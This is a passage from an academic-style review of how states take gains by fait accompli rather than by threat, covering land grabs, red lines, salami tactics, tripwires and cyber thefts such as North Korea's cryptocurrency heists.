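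While humiliation explains why defenders refuse demands, other writers study why governments want to seize land, particularly land that seems worth too little to justify the risk. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither the material value of disputed land nor the ethnicity of its inhabitants explains most attempts at conquest since 1945. More often, they write, actors seize territory "to be seen seizing it". They trace many of these attempts to officers seeking promotion or political office, especially in countries where the military has more political power.

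This would help explain the shortage of threats, because officers can seize land on their own but cannot issue an ultimatum on behalf of their government. In September 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese and began conquering the region without approval from Tokyo, though on a far larger scale than the seizures Altman and Lee have in mind. The Kargil operation of 1999 may be a more typical example. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said that the army had not told him the full plan. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who had by then overthrown him, denied this. Studies disagree about whether military rulers start more conflicts of all kinds, so the argument rests mainly on evidence about conflicts over land.

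Civilian politics can have a similar effect. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt dissertation, models an embattled government that takes land to improve its position at home. If both the government and its opposition value the land, the government seizes it to satisfy the opposition. If only the opposition values it, the government makes a smaller grab, provided that it has little to lose by doing so. A high risk of overthrow combined with poor information leads to worse-judged seizures that are more likely to escalate. The dissertation's statistical tests link rising domestic turbulence to land grabs, and its cases include the Falklands and the Sand War, which Morocco and Algeria fought over their border in 1963.

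A threat is risky for a government trying to impress a domestic audience, because the government looks weak if the defender refuses. But Hitler's popularity did not suffer when he got the Sudetenland by threat, so wanting public approval favours seizure only when the government doubts that a threat would work. The domestic explanations therefore rely partly on the others to explain that doubt. They are strongest at explaining why states run such risks for barren islands. The models of Tarar and Hastey don't explain this, because they assume that the land is worth having.

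### What becomes of the bargaining model of war

In a 2025 essay for IGCC, a University of California research institute, Lake and Wan describe the modern paradigm as the view that war is a failure of bargaining. If challengers usually take land without asking for it, this theory might seem to assume a negotiation that never happens.

Altman holds that an accepted seizure is a tacit bargain, in which the challenger proposes a new division by imposing it and the defender agrees by not fighting. Fearon had already modelled a fait accompli this way. In his model, the most a challenger can take without a war is also the most it could get by making a demand the defender believed. Seizures are therefore consistent with Fearon's basic claim that both sides can find divisions they prefer to war. His two main explanations for why they may still fight, private information and commitment problems, also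 still apply, since Tarar uses both to explain seizures.

Signalling matters less if most challengers gain land without first trying to convince anyone that they would fight. Their success then depends more on how well they estimate what the defender will tolerate. Signals still matter to a defender that wants to discourage a seizure and to a challenger that wants to keep what it has taken. In Hastey's model, the seizure is itself a signal that is sometimes misleading.

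If the theory counts an accepted seizure as a successful bargain and a resisted one as a failed bargain, no seizure could ever count against it. A stricter test is whether challengers limit their seizures to what defenders will tolerate. War is more likely when the land has inhabitants or a garrison, which shows that defenders tolerate some losses more than others. The persistence of small seizures in thinly populated places suggests that many challengers take this into account, though an officer seeking promotion has less reason to do so.

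A tacit bargain also settles less than a signed one, because the loser can keep its claim. The Dutch signed an agreement that gave up both West Irian and their claim to it. Ukraine did not fight for Crimea in 2014 but never accepted that it was Russian, and the United Arab Emirates still claims the islands that Iran took in 1971.

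## Keeping a seizure too small to fight over

Defenders usually draw red lines to discourage seizures, but a challenger can also use those lines to estimate how much it can take before the defender stops tolerating it.

Schelling thought a child must have invented the tactic of keeping each violation too small to fight over. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, with no more of him in the water than before, and soon he is wading. At each step the parent has to decide whether to enforce the rule now.

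### Four weaknesses in a red line

In his work on crises, Altman argues that red lines are especially vulnerable to faits accomplis if they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

A line is arbitrary when nothing sets it apart from other places where the defender could have drawn it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent. In July 2019, after the United States had left the agreement, Iran enriched uranium to about 4.5 per cent, a breach of less than one percentage point and too small for anyone to bomb Iran over. Iran reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April.

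A line is imprecise when the challenger can't tell exactly where it runs. President Obama said in August 2012 that he would reconsider using force in Syria if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. By the following spring the Syrian army had used small amounts several times, which did not clearly amount to "a whole bunch", and the United States did not attack.

An incomplete line leaves out something the defender cares about. In July 1961 President Kennedy promised to defend West Berlin and Western access to it. He promised nothing about movement between the two halves of the city, and in August East Germany closed the border between them. Alliance treaties often have similar gaps, some of them deliberate. The United States limited where several of its post-war treaties applied and kept the right to decide how much help to send.

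The last weakness is that the defender may be unable to tell whether anyone has crossed the line. When armed men seized government buildings in eastern Ukraine in 2014, Vladimir Putin insisted that they were local residents, and he went on denying a Russian role after captured soldiers admitted to being Russian paratroopers. (MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from an AI safety institute, raises the same difficulty about red lines for AI development.)

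Fixing one weakness in a red line can create another. Altman and Miller, who studied red lines against nuclear proliferation, compare lines drawn at enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one. A test is easy to detect and impossible to mistake for anything else, but a state that tests already has a bomb. A line at building a weapon is more useful, but the state can do that work where no inspector visits. A line at some level of enrichment comes early enough and inspectors can check it, but the level is arbitrary. Declaring a line clearly makes it more precise but does little about its other weaknesses, which is presumably part of why Altman warns elsewhere that a clear declaration is no panacea.

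The line against opening fire has none, or almost none, of these weaknesses, because both sides in a crisis can usually tell when one has fired on the other. Altman's article *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) examines how states in a crisis gain what they can without crossing that line, and its main case is the Berlin Blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The Western powers would have had to push troops through to reopen them, so they flew supplies in instead. To stop the flights, the Soviets would have had to shoot down aircraft. Neither side fired, and in May 1949 the Soviets lifted the blockade.

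### Ambiguous places

Altman finds that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted territorial grey areas, either borders whose location was unclear or islands between the main territories of two states.

By itself, that figure would be weak evidence that challengers prefer ambiguous places. Land grabs are by definition seizures of disputed land, and much disputed land is disputed because the border is unclear. To establish a preference, we would need to know how many ambiguous places challengers left alone. But Altman also finds that seizures in ambiguous places are more likely to make a gain without provoking war, which gives challengers a reason to prefer them.

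Perejil is an uninhabited rock about 250 metres off Morocco that Spain claims. In July 2002 a dozen Moroccans landed there and put up a flag. Spanish commandos removed them about a week later without hurting anyone, and both countries left the island empty again. Colas, drawing on Altman's research, says that a vigorous military response while a seizure is under way is often enough to make it fail.

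A challenger can also look for signs of how much the defender values the land. Colas compares disputed territory to a property market in which each state tries to influence the other's valuation. One sign is the presence of troops, and most faits accomplis since 1990 have targeted land without a garrison. Another is whether a government makes historical claims, even though these rarely convince foreigners. Colas mentions a centuries-old book that was supposed to prove China's rights in the South China Sea, but when the BBC asked about it, its owner turned out to have lost it. A government that goes to this much trouble probably cares about the land, while one that makes no claim may seem not to. A defender can also make a seizure less attractive by linking it to an unrelated matter. Colas's speculative example is for the United States to cut Chinese student visas in response to expansion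 in the South China Sea.

### Maass's model of salami tactics

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who boasted in the late 1940s of having made rival parties cut off their own members slice by slice. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass uses a two-stage model to work out when the approach should appeal to a state. The state first decides whether to seize something from its rival. The rival then accepts the loss or retaliates, which can include sanctions as well as war.

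Let *i* be the value of what the state takes, and *f* the further losses that the rival fears if it does nothing. Retaliating costs the rival *r* and has a probability *v* of reversing the seizure. (Maass writes *f* as *x* with a subscript.) If the rival accepts, it loses *i* + *f*. If it retaliates, it pays *r* and still has a 1 − *v* chance of losing *i* + *f*. It should therefore accept when

*r* > *v*(*i* + *f*),

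which means that retaliating would cost more than it could expect to save.

Suppose that *r* is 4, *v* is 0.5 and *f* is 3. The rival will accept the loss of any slice worth less than 4/0.5 − 3, or 5. Suppose also that the challenger loses 2 by making the seizure, which opens the way to further gains that the challenger values at 1. If the challenger is sure that the rival will accept, it benefits from taking any slice worth more than 2 − 1, or 1. It should look for a slice worth between 1 and 5, and as close to 5 as it is willing to risk.

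Here the challenger does better by taking a slice too small to provoke retaliation. A slice worth just under 5 leaves it almost 4 better off. A slice worth 6 provokes retaliation that has an even chance of reversing the seizure, so its expected value is 0.5 × (6 + 1) − 2, or 1.5, before subtracting any punishment.

In practice the challenger isn't sure how much it can take without provoking retaliation. If it takes a slice worth 4 and retaliation would inflict a punishment of 3, the seizure is worth attempting only if the challenger thinks the defender has more than about a 43 per cent chance of accepting it.

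In general, the smallest slice worth taking is *c* − *g*, where *c* is the cost of the seizure and *g* is the value of the further gains the challenger expects. The largest slice the rival will accept is *r*/*v* − *f*. Maass's five conditions all widen the range between these two limits.

| Condition | What a challenger can do about it |
|---|---|
| Retaliation would be costly (high *r*) | Threaten to hit back, and claim that the place is a core interest |
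| Reversal is unlikely (low *v*) | Change the situation on the ground quickly |
| The seizure is cheap (low *c*) | Use local sympathisers, and choose places that matter little to the rival |
| The rival does not fear further seizures (low *f*) | Offer a legal justification, declare limited aims, blame private citizens |
| The challenger expects further gains (high *g*) | Start with a slice that opens the way to others |

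The last two conflict. The strategy is most attractive to a state that plans to seize more later, but it works best if the rival believes the state won't.

Maass also allows that a state may expect punishment and go ahead anyway, because the gain is valuable and hard to reverse. He uses this to explain why Russia took Crimea despite the prospect of sanctions, which the Russian prime minister later said had cost the country more than $100 billion. The model doesn't explain as well why Western governments imposed those sanctions. In it, the only benefit of retaliating is the chance of reversing the seizure, and few people can have expected sanctions to return Crimea to Ukraine. Governments also punish a seizure to discourage the next one, but the model leaves this out, because in it retaliation reduces later losses only if it reverses the first seizure.

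### Florida

Maass's main case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain between 1810 and 1819. When the acquisition began, Spain was fighting a civil war at home and held Florida with a handful of weak forts.

In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to tell the people of West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. That September, rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge and declared independence. A month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the district. He said that a crisis there had overturned Spanish authority, but didn't mention that he had encouraged it.

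Another agent, George Mathews, tried the same thing in East Florida. In March 1812 he gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves Patriots and seized the border town of Fernandina and Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disowned Mathews but told the governor of Georgia not to force the Patriots to return the territory. In April 1813, the Spanish garrison at Mobile surrendered to American forces without a fight.

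The largest seizure came in 1818, when General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than a thousand men and orders to deal with the Seminoles. He went on to take every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, and had ordered its capture too before President James Monroe stopped him. Monroe rebuked Jackson strongly enough to convince the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that the general had acted on his own. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams then used the seizures to press Onís, warning him that Spain would have no Florida left to give unless they reached agreement soon.

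Spain could not spare the troops to retaliate because its South American colonies were in revolt. It hoped for help from the other European monarchies, but at a conference in October 1818, to which they had not invited the Spanish king, they agreed to refuse it military aid. In December Adams threatened to recognise the rebel republics in Latin America. Spain signed the treaty in 1819. The United States got Florida and agreed to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain.

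In return, Spain most wanted a border with Mexico that was "natural and clearly defined", in Onís's words. It got one, which ran along named rivers and the 42nd parallel to the Pacific. Six years later Adams, by then president, told his minister in Mexico to ask about moving the border.

All five of Maass's conditions are easy to find in this case, but he chose it because it fitted his model closely, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The United States annexed Baton Rouge and Mobile without asking, but Spain ceded the rest after Adams had made at least one explicit threat, which looks more like coercion than a fait accompli. Salami tactics had prepared the way for that demand, because the earlier seizures made the threat credible and left Spain with little to lose by giving in.

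Russia's approach to Georgia was similar. For years it subsidised the separatist government of South Ossetia and gave Russian passports to its residents. In August 2008, after separatist attacks, Georgia's president launched an assault on the region. Russia cited the assault to justify a five-day war, took control of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region, and recognised both as independent. Russian troops have since moved the border fences forward from time to time, often at night. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else. Its defence secretary, Robert Gates, said the United States had spent 45 years trying to avoid a military confrontation with Russia and he saw no reason to change.

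The seizure did not avoid a war with Georgia, so it was a fait accompli mainly towards the United States. The night-time fence moves are a purer example. Each one takes a few fields, and no Georgian government is likely to start a war with Russia over so little land.

### Tripwires

A defender that cannot match the challenger's strength in a vulnerable place can station a tripwire there, a force too small to stop an attack but whose loss is supposed to bring a larger power into the war. Schelling's example was West Berlin, where about 12,000 Allied troops, some 7,000 of them American, faced the Soviet army. He asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought no American president could have let the matter drop after their deaths.

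A garrison removes much of the ambiguity that challengers exploit, because it marks a visible boundary and anyone who wants the land has to attack the troops there. Altman thinks such tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis, and he considers Japan's failure to put one on the Senkaku Islands a serious vulnerability. But he warns that landing troops on a disputed island can itself be a provocation and a fait accompli, and that the opportunity to do it shrinks as the challenger grows stronger. He also cautions that a small ally's troops may deter nobody, while the place may not be worth the risk to the United States of stationing American troops there.

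In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) doubt that losing a small force would have the effect Schelling expected. The American public did not demand a larger war after bombers killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983, or after the deaths in Mogadishu ten years later, and both missions ended in withdrawal. After German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 people, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

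They also question the Berlin example. Documents from Soviet and East German archives contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin. The garrison can't have deterred an attack that nobody was planning. (It may of course be part of the reason nobody was planning one, which archives are not good at showing.)

Korea is their best evidence, because a large American force there apparently deterred Stalin and a later tripwire force did not. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By that September the North Koreans thought that between 500 and 2,400 American troops were left. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion, provided it was quick, telling Kim that "Southerners and Americans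 should not have time to come to their senses."

Between those two conversations, the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough by itself to cause the invasion. But Stalin kept asking about the troops, including what they could do in a fight.

Reiter and Poast's other case is a counterfactual about stationing British troops in Belgium before 1914. German generals planning to invade Belgium expected that Britain would eventually fight, but they went ahead because they thought its army would arrive too late. Reiter and Poast conclude that a token British force in Belgium would have changed nothing, but that one large enough to slow the advance might have kept Germany from attacking.

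Both cases concern brute force against a whole country. A general staff that has already accepted a war with Britain won't be deterred by a greater risk of one. A challenger attempting a fait accompli has much more reason to worry about a garrison of any size. So the evidence against tripwires is much weaker for small land grabs than for large invasions.

Reiter and Poast would answer that a quick seizure can discourage even a power that wants revenge from intervening. If the challenger takes an island or a mountain range and digs in, it becomes harder to drive out. In Maass's terms, the garrison's deaths may make the larger power angrier, but the seizure also raises *r* and lowers *v*.

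### What the public would support

Political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave tested whether tripwires affect American opinion. In their experiment, described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), 1,200 people read pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 details, including whether American troops were stationed in the country under attack.

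| Detail of the scenario | Change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops present, compared with none | +3 points |
| A few thousand US troops present, compared with none | +3 points |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | +5 points |
| Intervention would probably fail, compared with almost certain success | −15 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −17 points |

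The presence of troops mattered very little compared with the prospects of the war. But nobody in these scenarios had attacked the American troops, so the experiment did not test how the public responds when a tripwire is triggered. Musgrave and Ward's later paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), reports two experiments in which the troops were attacked. Support for escalation still rose only modestly, and the increase seemed to come more from a wish for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation.

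These results are a problem for Schelling's argument as it applies to voters, but less of one for tripwires in general. Reading about imaginary deaths in a survey is not much like seeing real ones on the news, and a president may respond to an attack for reasons that have little to do with polls. Soldiers under attack also tend to shoot back without waiting for public opinion. Once they do, the challenger has the fight it was trying to avoid, though it may still be able to keep the fighting small.

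### Kofman's criticism of American planning

Kofman argues that American planners have prepared for the wrong seizures. He thinks a challenger planning a fait accompli starts with a piece of land that it wants and a belief that the other side won't fight for it, and that the military balance matters much less. Argentina, for example, did not decide to invade the Falklands by comparing its navy with Britain's. American planners start with the military balance instead. They see that Russia and China have missiles that could keep American forces at a distance, and infer that the two countries plan to use the delay to conquer an American ally.

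In one popular scenario, Russia seizes the Suwałki corridor, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania. Kofman points out that Russia has no claim to it and no obvious use for it, and would first have to take over Belarus. He considers a town on the Estonian border or the demilitarised Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard a more plausible target, though still an unlikely one. China does want Taiwan, but invading it would mean a huge war. A fait accompli would more likely target one of the small islands Taiwan controls.

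He suggests a cheap remedy, which is to station small forces on the territory at risk. Sweden has done this on the island of Gotland, and Russia has done it in the Kuril Islands, which Japan claims. Allies can often do this for themselves, and each additional unit after the first few adds much less. Reiter and Poast want larger forces, and cite a RAND war game in which Russian troops reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a company of infantry on Gotland makes it hard to take the island without a fight but would not stop an army that was prepared to fight.

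Kofman argued in 2020 that Russia would need to conquer Belarus first. That is no longer much of an obstacle, since the Belarusian government let Russia launch part of its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine from Belarus. The invasion also showed that a large war of conquest in Europe was less far-fetched than he had suggested. But his main point still holds, because the invasion was not a fait accompli and Ukraine had no alliance with the United States. He also concedes that his remedy does not work everywhere. It is hard to keep a garrison on a bare reef or a mountain pass, and harder to convince anyone that the reef is worth a war. Altman notes that in the Spratly Islands, China could wait for bad weather to force a garrison to evacuate temporarily.

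### What a rival learns from each slice

Even where there is no garrison, a challenger can't keep taking slices indefinitely. In the numerical example, the rival would accept a slice worth up to 5 because it feared further losses of only 3. If it fears losses of 7 after one or two seizures, the most it will accept falls to 4/0.5 − 7, or 1, which is no more than the smallest slice worth taking. The limit falls only because the rival has revised its opinion of what the challenger wants, with no change in the military balance.

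Hitler ran into this limit, although he had got the Sudetenland by threat rather than by fait accompli. In September 1938 he called it his last territorial demand in Europe, but six months later he occupied Prague. Within weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland. Hitler next demanded Danzig, which was a smaller gain than the Sudetenland and, unlike Prague, a mainly German city. But by then the British government was no longer judging each demand on its own.

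The Western response to Russia hardened in the same way. Russia faced almost no penalty over Georgia in 2008 but heavy sanctions over Ukraine in 2014. In 2016, NATO agreed to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. Crimea was also a bigger and more blatant seizure than anything in Georgia, so repetition doesn't explain all of the difference.

Learning what a challenger wants does not help a rival that cannot act on the knowledge. Spain understood by 1818 that the United States wanted all of Florida, and Spanish officials called American conduct Machiavellian, but retaliation was still too great a burden. Maass points out that the challenger can also learn, even from a failed seizure, what the rival cares about and where to try next.

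A seizure also reveals the challenger's method, and a method that relies on confusion is hard to use twice. Ukraine's new government did not fight the unmarked soldiers in Crimea, but when similar men began taking over towns in eastern Ukraine a few weeks later, it sent in the army. It had more at stake on the mainland and more time to organise, but it also had a good idea by then of who the masked men might be. Russia had to send regular troops that summer to save the separatists from defeat, and the war went on for years.

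## Gains that can be taken and concessions that must be given

A state can take land without another government's cooperation, and Altman points out that the same is true of some other gains, such as advancing its nuclear programme or arming a rival's rebels. But if it wants diplomatic recognition, or wants the rival to stop arming rebels, another government has to act. The record of how states gain territory is therefore a poor guide to how they win such concessions.

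China's Communists made both kinds of gain. They took the mainland by force in 1949, but the United States kept recognising the defeated government on Taiwan until 1979. No further victory on the mainland could have changed that, because only the United States could grant its recognition.

Threats sometimes work well for concessions that only the target government can make. In the autumn of 1998 Turkey moved troops to the Syrian border and threatened war unless Syria stopped sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of a Kurdish insurgency in Turkey. Syria expelled him within weeks and signed an agreement to end its support for his organisation. Turkey could have seized a strip of Syria instead, but it didn't want territory. The Soviet Union also sought a concession of this kind in 1956, when it demanded that France stop its operations at Suez, in one of the few successful nuclear threats in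 Sechser's data.

### Producing a gain and keeping it

It helps to sort other gains by whether the challenger can produce the outcome alone and then keep it without the other side's cooperation. Cooperation has to mean action here, because every fait accompli depends on the defender's restraint. Argentina needed Britain to do nothing about the Falklands, whereas a state that wants inspections or regular payments needs officials on the other side to keep doing their jobs.

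| Gain | Can the challenger produce it alone? | Must the other side act for the challenger to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed land | Yes | No |
| Copied designs or data | Yes | No, though making use of them may need its help |
| Money | Often | Depends on who controls the account |
| A position in orbit | Yes | No |
| Diplomatic recognition | No | Yes |
| An end to support for rebels | No | Yes |

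Technology is easier to copy than to use, because a thief with a stolen design still needs skilled people, machines and parts to make anything from it. In *Policy Roundtable*, a debate on cyber conflict published by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, the political scientist Joshua Rovner writes that China has tried to use stolen information to reduce its military disadvantages "with mixed results".

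Taking over a technology company can fail for a similar reason. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under an emergency law that gave it power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It did not need Beijing's agreement. But Nexperia sent most of its chips to China for the last stages of production, and China blocked their export. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November, after China had started allowing exports again, the Dutch government suspended its order.

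Gold in a captured vault belongs, in practice, to the captor, but a bank balance is a record that the bank keeps and can freeze. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves. They could do this at once because the money was already in their own financial institutions. In 2016 North Korean hackers tried to move nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladeshi central bank's account in New York. Banks stopped most of the transfers, but the hackers took about $81 million.

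Positions in orbit are more like land. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, and satellites that are too close together can interfere with each other's signals. States register positions with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which cannot remove a satellite from a position registered to another state. In 1993 an Indonesian company put a satellite in a position that Tonga had claimed, and Tonga could do little except protest and negotiate. Indonesia needed nothing from Tonga or anyone else except that they not drown out the satellite's signals, much as a garrison on a captured island needs others not to attack it.

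A rival generally has to change its policy itself, though a challenger can sometimes produce the same effect for a while. Sabotage at Iran's Natanz plant, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, had broken about a thousand uranium centrifuges by 2010, but Iran replaced them. Iran limited enrichment for longer under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which it signed in return for sanctions relief.

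A state that can't get a concession may be able to take a substitute for it. Only the Security Council can lift the United Nations sanctions on North Korea, but North Korea can steal money to replace some of the income they block.

### Exploitation instead of coercion

Outside of land disputes, scholars have developed the idea furthest in cyberspace. Fischerkeller argued in 2020 that American cyber strategy relied too much on threats and signals, when the states doing the most damage weren't making threats. China was stealing intellectual property, which cost the American economy an estimated $250 billion to $600 billion a year. North Korea was stealing money for its missiles. Neither had coerced the United States into giving anything up.

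Challengers on land look for weaknesses in red lines, so Altman recommends drawing better lines. Fischerkeller thinks this would achieve little in cyberspace, where attackers exploit software flaws and misplaced trust. In 2017, attackers used one publicly known flaw to extort money, destroy data, steal from bank customers and mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, all within seven months. A government relying on red lines would have had to foresee and forbid each of these uses. Fischerkeller would prefer that the government find such flaws first and either repair them or exploit them against the rival.

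He also expects that an intruder can repeat small thefts across hundreds of companies until they shift the balance of power, whereas a land grab usually yields a small piece of territory. These thefts resemble salami tactics, except that the victim may not notice them.

Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed these ideas into cyber persistence theory, set out in their 2022 book. The theory starts from the fact that computer networks connect all states to one another all the time. Rivals are therefore in "constant contact" in cyberspace, whereas on land they meet at a border or in a crisis. A state can escape this contact only by disconnecting.

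According to a review by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, the book describes cyberspace as resilient overall but vulnerable in its parts. States can therefore exploit individual weaknesses without much fear of bringing down the whole network. A state that waits to be attacked leaves the initiative to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep searching for weaknesses in other states' systems and repairing its own. Ward's *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2023), a review with the same title as the book, quotes the book's ranking of what states do in cyberspace, which puts faits accomplis first and direct clashes between states' cyber forces second.

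According to the theory, most of this activity should stay below the level of an armed attack, because states can gain a good deal there without risking a war. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result "agreed competition", though the agreement is tacit. In 2018, US Cyber Command, the military organisation responsible for American cyber operations, adopted a strategy along these lines called "persistent engagement".

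### The stolen personnel records

Fischerkeller's example of a cyber fait accompli is China's theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015. The thieves got information about roughly 22 million people, including the detailed forms on which applicants for security clearances report their families, debts and foreign contacts. They needed no American cooperation to take the records, and the United States could not get the secrets back.

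Fischerkeller's 2020 definition, in which the target chooses to relent, covered the theft only after its discovery. He and Harknett later widened the definition in their roundtable contribution to include cases where the target is "unaware of the loss or is unable or unwilling to respond".

Of these targets, only the unwilling one is in Ukraine's position over Crimea. The wider definition probably gives a more accurate description of what intruders do, but it counts almost any successful theft or act of spying as a fait accompli.

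Dale Peterson's *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure* applies the definition to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that gained access to the networks of American utilities and transport systems. Peterson, who writes about the security of industrial systems, notes that the United States was at first unaware of the intrusions and then did little beyond making statements and holding hearings. He leaves out that the FBI removed the intruders' software from hundreds of American routers, but this repaired the routers without retaliating against China, which could try again.

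The episode also shows how badly the comparison with land can fit. To retake an island, a defender has to attack the troops on it, so it must choose between fighting and accepting the loss. That choice makes a fait accompli on land effective, but a defender whose network has been breached doesn't face it. It can remove the intruder without attacking anyone, although this may be slow and expensive, and it can't recover secrets that are already in Beijing even by fighting. It may still have to decide whether to punish the intruder.

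### North Korea's thefts

When Fischerkeller wrote in 2020, the usual figure for North Korea's thefts from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges was $2 billion. In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, TRM Labs, a company that traces such funds, puts the total since 2017 at $12.8 billion by the end of October 2026. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the later one leaves out ordinary money stolen from banks.

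Half of the new total came from one theft. On or about 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from the accounts of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI publicly blamed North Korea that Saturday. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, puts the sum at 22 per cent of the country's gross domestic product in 2025.

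TRM's figures imply that earlier thefts totaled about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, while The Nation's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with US$2 billion in 2025* (2025) gives a total of roughly $6.75 billion from Chainalysis, another tracing company. The difference, which is small compared with the Binance theft, is presumably about which attacks to attribute to North Korea.

The fate of the stolen money illustrates the second question, whether a challenger can keep a gain without anyone's cooperation. North Korea could take all of the money alone, but it could keep only what others could not freeze. Some cryptocurrencies have an issuer that can freeze them, much as a bank can freeze an account. After the theft, issuers and the security council of one network froze nearly $2.7 billion, about two-fifths of the total. TRM found that the thieves still held $2.4 billion, all of it in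 currencies that no issuer could freeze. In late November the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced proceedings to forfeit more than $1.1 billion of the stolen funds.

Governments responded cautiously. President Trump said he wasn't sure North Korea was responsible, "but if it is, we'll talk to them about it". The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026) reports that the State Department asked other countries to enforce existing sanctions, and that South Korea was considering new ones but had not decided. A state attempting a fait accompli hopes for this kind of response, though a month is too short to rule out a stronger one.

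The defender is less clear in this case. Binance is a private company with customers around the world. The thieves took nothing from the American or South Korean government, so neither had a loss it was bound to recover, though both had reasons to object because the money may pay for missiles aimed at them. Restraint is therefore probably easier for them than it was for Ukraine or Britain, and the case is a weaker test of whether states will tolerate a direct loss.

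Fischerkeller and Harknett see the thefts as a campaign to undermine the sanctions, and so as a way of resisting coercion. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Lee that even if half of the Binance money came back, North Korea could keep billions. He thinks this income and closer relations with Russia and China leave Kim Jong Un with less reason to compromise over nuclear weapons. North Korea's support for Russia's war in Ukraine is another cause. Lee reports an estimate that it has earned the country $22 billion since 2022, more than all the cryptocurrency North Korea has stolen.

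North Korea has used threats when it wanted something it could not take. In 2014 hackers whom the FBI linked to its government destroyed data at Sony Pictures and published private emails. They then threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim. The hackers could damage the studio by themselves, but they needed Sony to withdraw the film. Sony cancelled the release, then changed its mind a few days later and showed the film online and in a few hundred cinemas.

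### Spying under another name?

Rovner and Jon Lindsay, another contributor to the roundtable, think the concept of intelligence work already describes most of this activity well. Rovner defines an intelligence contest as a struggle over information in which success means "keeping the other side in the dark". A state that seizes land can't keep the defender in the dark, and a fait accompli requires the defender to know what it has lost.

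Fischerkeller and Harknett treated secrecy as optional for an intruder, who could, for example, let the victim work out who was responsible. A critique in Lawfare responds that cyber operations usually have to hide both the activity and its author, so "secrecy is a necessity, not an option". If so, most cyber operations can't be faits accomplis in Altman's sense until they have either finished or failed.

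Governments also treat some spying as normal. *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, an article published by the CIA, suggests that a government could describe spying on its military network as "undesirable but expected" and the theft of test data from a virology laboratory as intolerable. In *The spy who pwned me*, Jones notes that American intelligence officers spoke very differently about Chinese espionage and Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Michael Hayden, who had led the National Security Agency and the CIA, considered the personnel records a legitimate target and blamed his own government for failing to protect them. If both sides accept that states steal each other's secrets, a successful theft is part of the status quo and doesn't openly change it.

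Fischerkeller concedes part of this. He writes that most cyber faits accomplis do not try to change the rules of cyberspace, and that the term "more often describes a strategic choice" than a form of bargaining. Land seizures connect to the theory of war because the defender accepts a new division by not fighting, and Fischerkeller gives up that feature for most cyber faits accomplis. The North Korean thefts are good evidence for his remaining claim that states can make important gains without threatening anyone.

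The two sides of the roundtable disagree more sharply about how large such gains can become. Lindsay argues that deception is hard to scale because valuable targets are harder to fool and each new target requires its own deception. Fischerkeller and Harknett reply that Chinese operators have targeted hundreds or thousands of American companies and that many small gains can add up to a strategic one.

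North Korea's record doesn't fit either argument neatly. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM's $12.8 billion total, so a few enormous successes contributed much more than steady accumulation did. But the largest exchange in the world should have been among the hardest targets to fool. One analyst Lee interviewed observed that a thief may only need to compromise one person with the right access rather than defeat a financial system.

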